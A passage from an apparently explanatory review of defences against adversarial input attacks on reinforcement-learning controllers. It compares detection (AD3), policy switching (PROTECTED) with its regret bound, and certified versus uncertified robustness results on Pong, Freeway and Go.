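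An attacker who knows about AD3 could interfere less often. Tekgul and Marchal note that this would also make the attack less effective, but they leave attacks on a few chosen steps to future work. A perfectly hidden attack of the kind Franzmeyer and colleagues describe would leave the action frequencies unchanged, so AD3 would not detect it.

### Switching between several policies

Liu and colleagues' method, PROTECTED, protects a controller by training several policies in advance and learning during operation which one works best. The cart, for example, could have a policy with a 50 cm threshold for no tampering, one with a 55 cm threshold for shifts of up to 5 cm, and one with a 65 cm threshold for shifts of up to 15 cm. During training, the method searches for policies that are not redundant. A policy is redundant if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every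 attacker.

At the start of each run, the controller picks a policy at random according to a set of weights. After the run, it increases the weights of policies that have earned high rewards. It runs only one policy network per decision, so the method adds almost nothing to the response time.

The guarantee concerns regret, which is how much less the controller earns than the best single policy in its set would have earned. With *K* policies and *T* runs, the average regret, as a share of the highest possible return, is at most

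2√(K ln K / T)

With five policies, this limit is 57% after 100 runs and falls to 10% only after about 3,200. It exceeds 100% during the first 32 runs, so it guarantees nothing then. The controller may learn faster in practice, but it can't change policy during a run, and one successful attack may be enough to destroy a vehicle. The controller also needs accurate reward measurements, which Franzmeyer and colleagues assume a deployed policy doesn't have.

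Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can efficiently guarantee low regret compared with every possible policy, even if the attacker can replace each state with only one false alternative. Their proof uses false states that behave very differently from the true ones. They suggest that the result may not apply if the attacker can make only small changes and similar states behave similarly. A limit on tampering may therefore help even a defence that issues no certificates.

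### Comparing defences on the same tasks

Pong gives the clearest comparison between certified and uncertified protection. Tekgul and Marchal tested a policy trained with SA-MDP, which penalises sensitivity to small changes, here up to 1/255. It won every game 21–0 against all five attacks when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.01. S-DQN's certificates cover changes only about a seventh as large. The SA-MDP policy needs one network run per decision, but its result covers only the attacks tested.

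The same Pong policy lost almost every game when the limit rose to 0.02, or about five brightness levels. In Freeway, the score was still about 30 at that limit and 21 at 0.05, compared with 34 for an undefended policy without an attack. A designer could have tested the Pong policy at 0.01 and had no warning of the collapse at 0.02. A certificate would at least have shown the limit up to which the guarantee held.

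Franzmeyer and colleagues compared policy smoothing with training against a learned attacker, which provides no certificate. For input changes of up to 0.05, smoothing improved performance under attack by 61% and adversarial training by 10%. For changes of up to 0.2, the improvements were 15% and 8%. On these tasks, the method that can provide a certificate was therefore also the more effective one, and it adds little time because it needs only one extra noise sample per decision. This advantage may not carry over to per-decision certificates, which need many network runs.

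Differences in testing make broader comparisons difficult. Tekgul and Marchal timed their attacks but not the defences, so their study doesn't show whether Visual Foresight, a defence that predicts each new frame from earlier ones, can do so within 16 ms. The Go researchers trained new opponents against every defence and reported the computing power this took, but they measured the defender's thinking time in visits, not seconds. Demontis and colleagues note that researchers have tried only some of the known attacks on image classifiers against reinforcement learning, so a policy that has passed the usual tests may not have faced the attack that works best against it.
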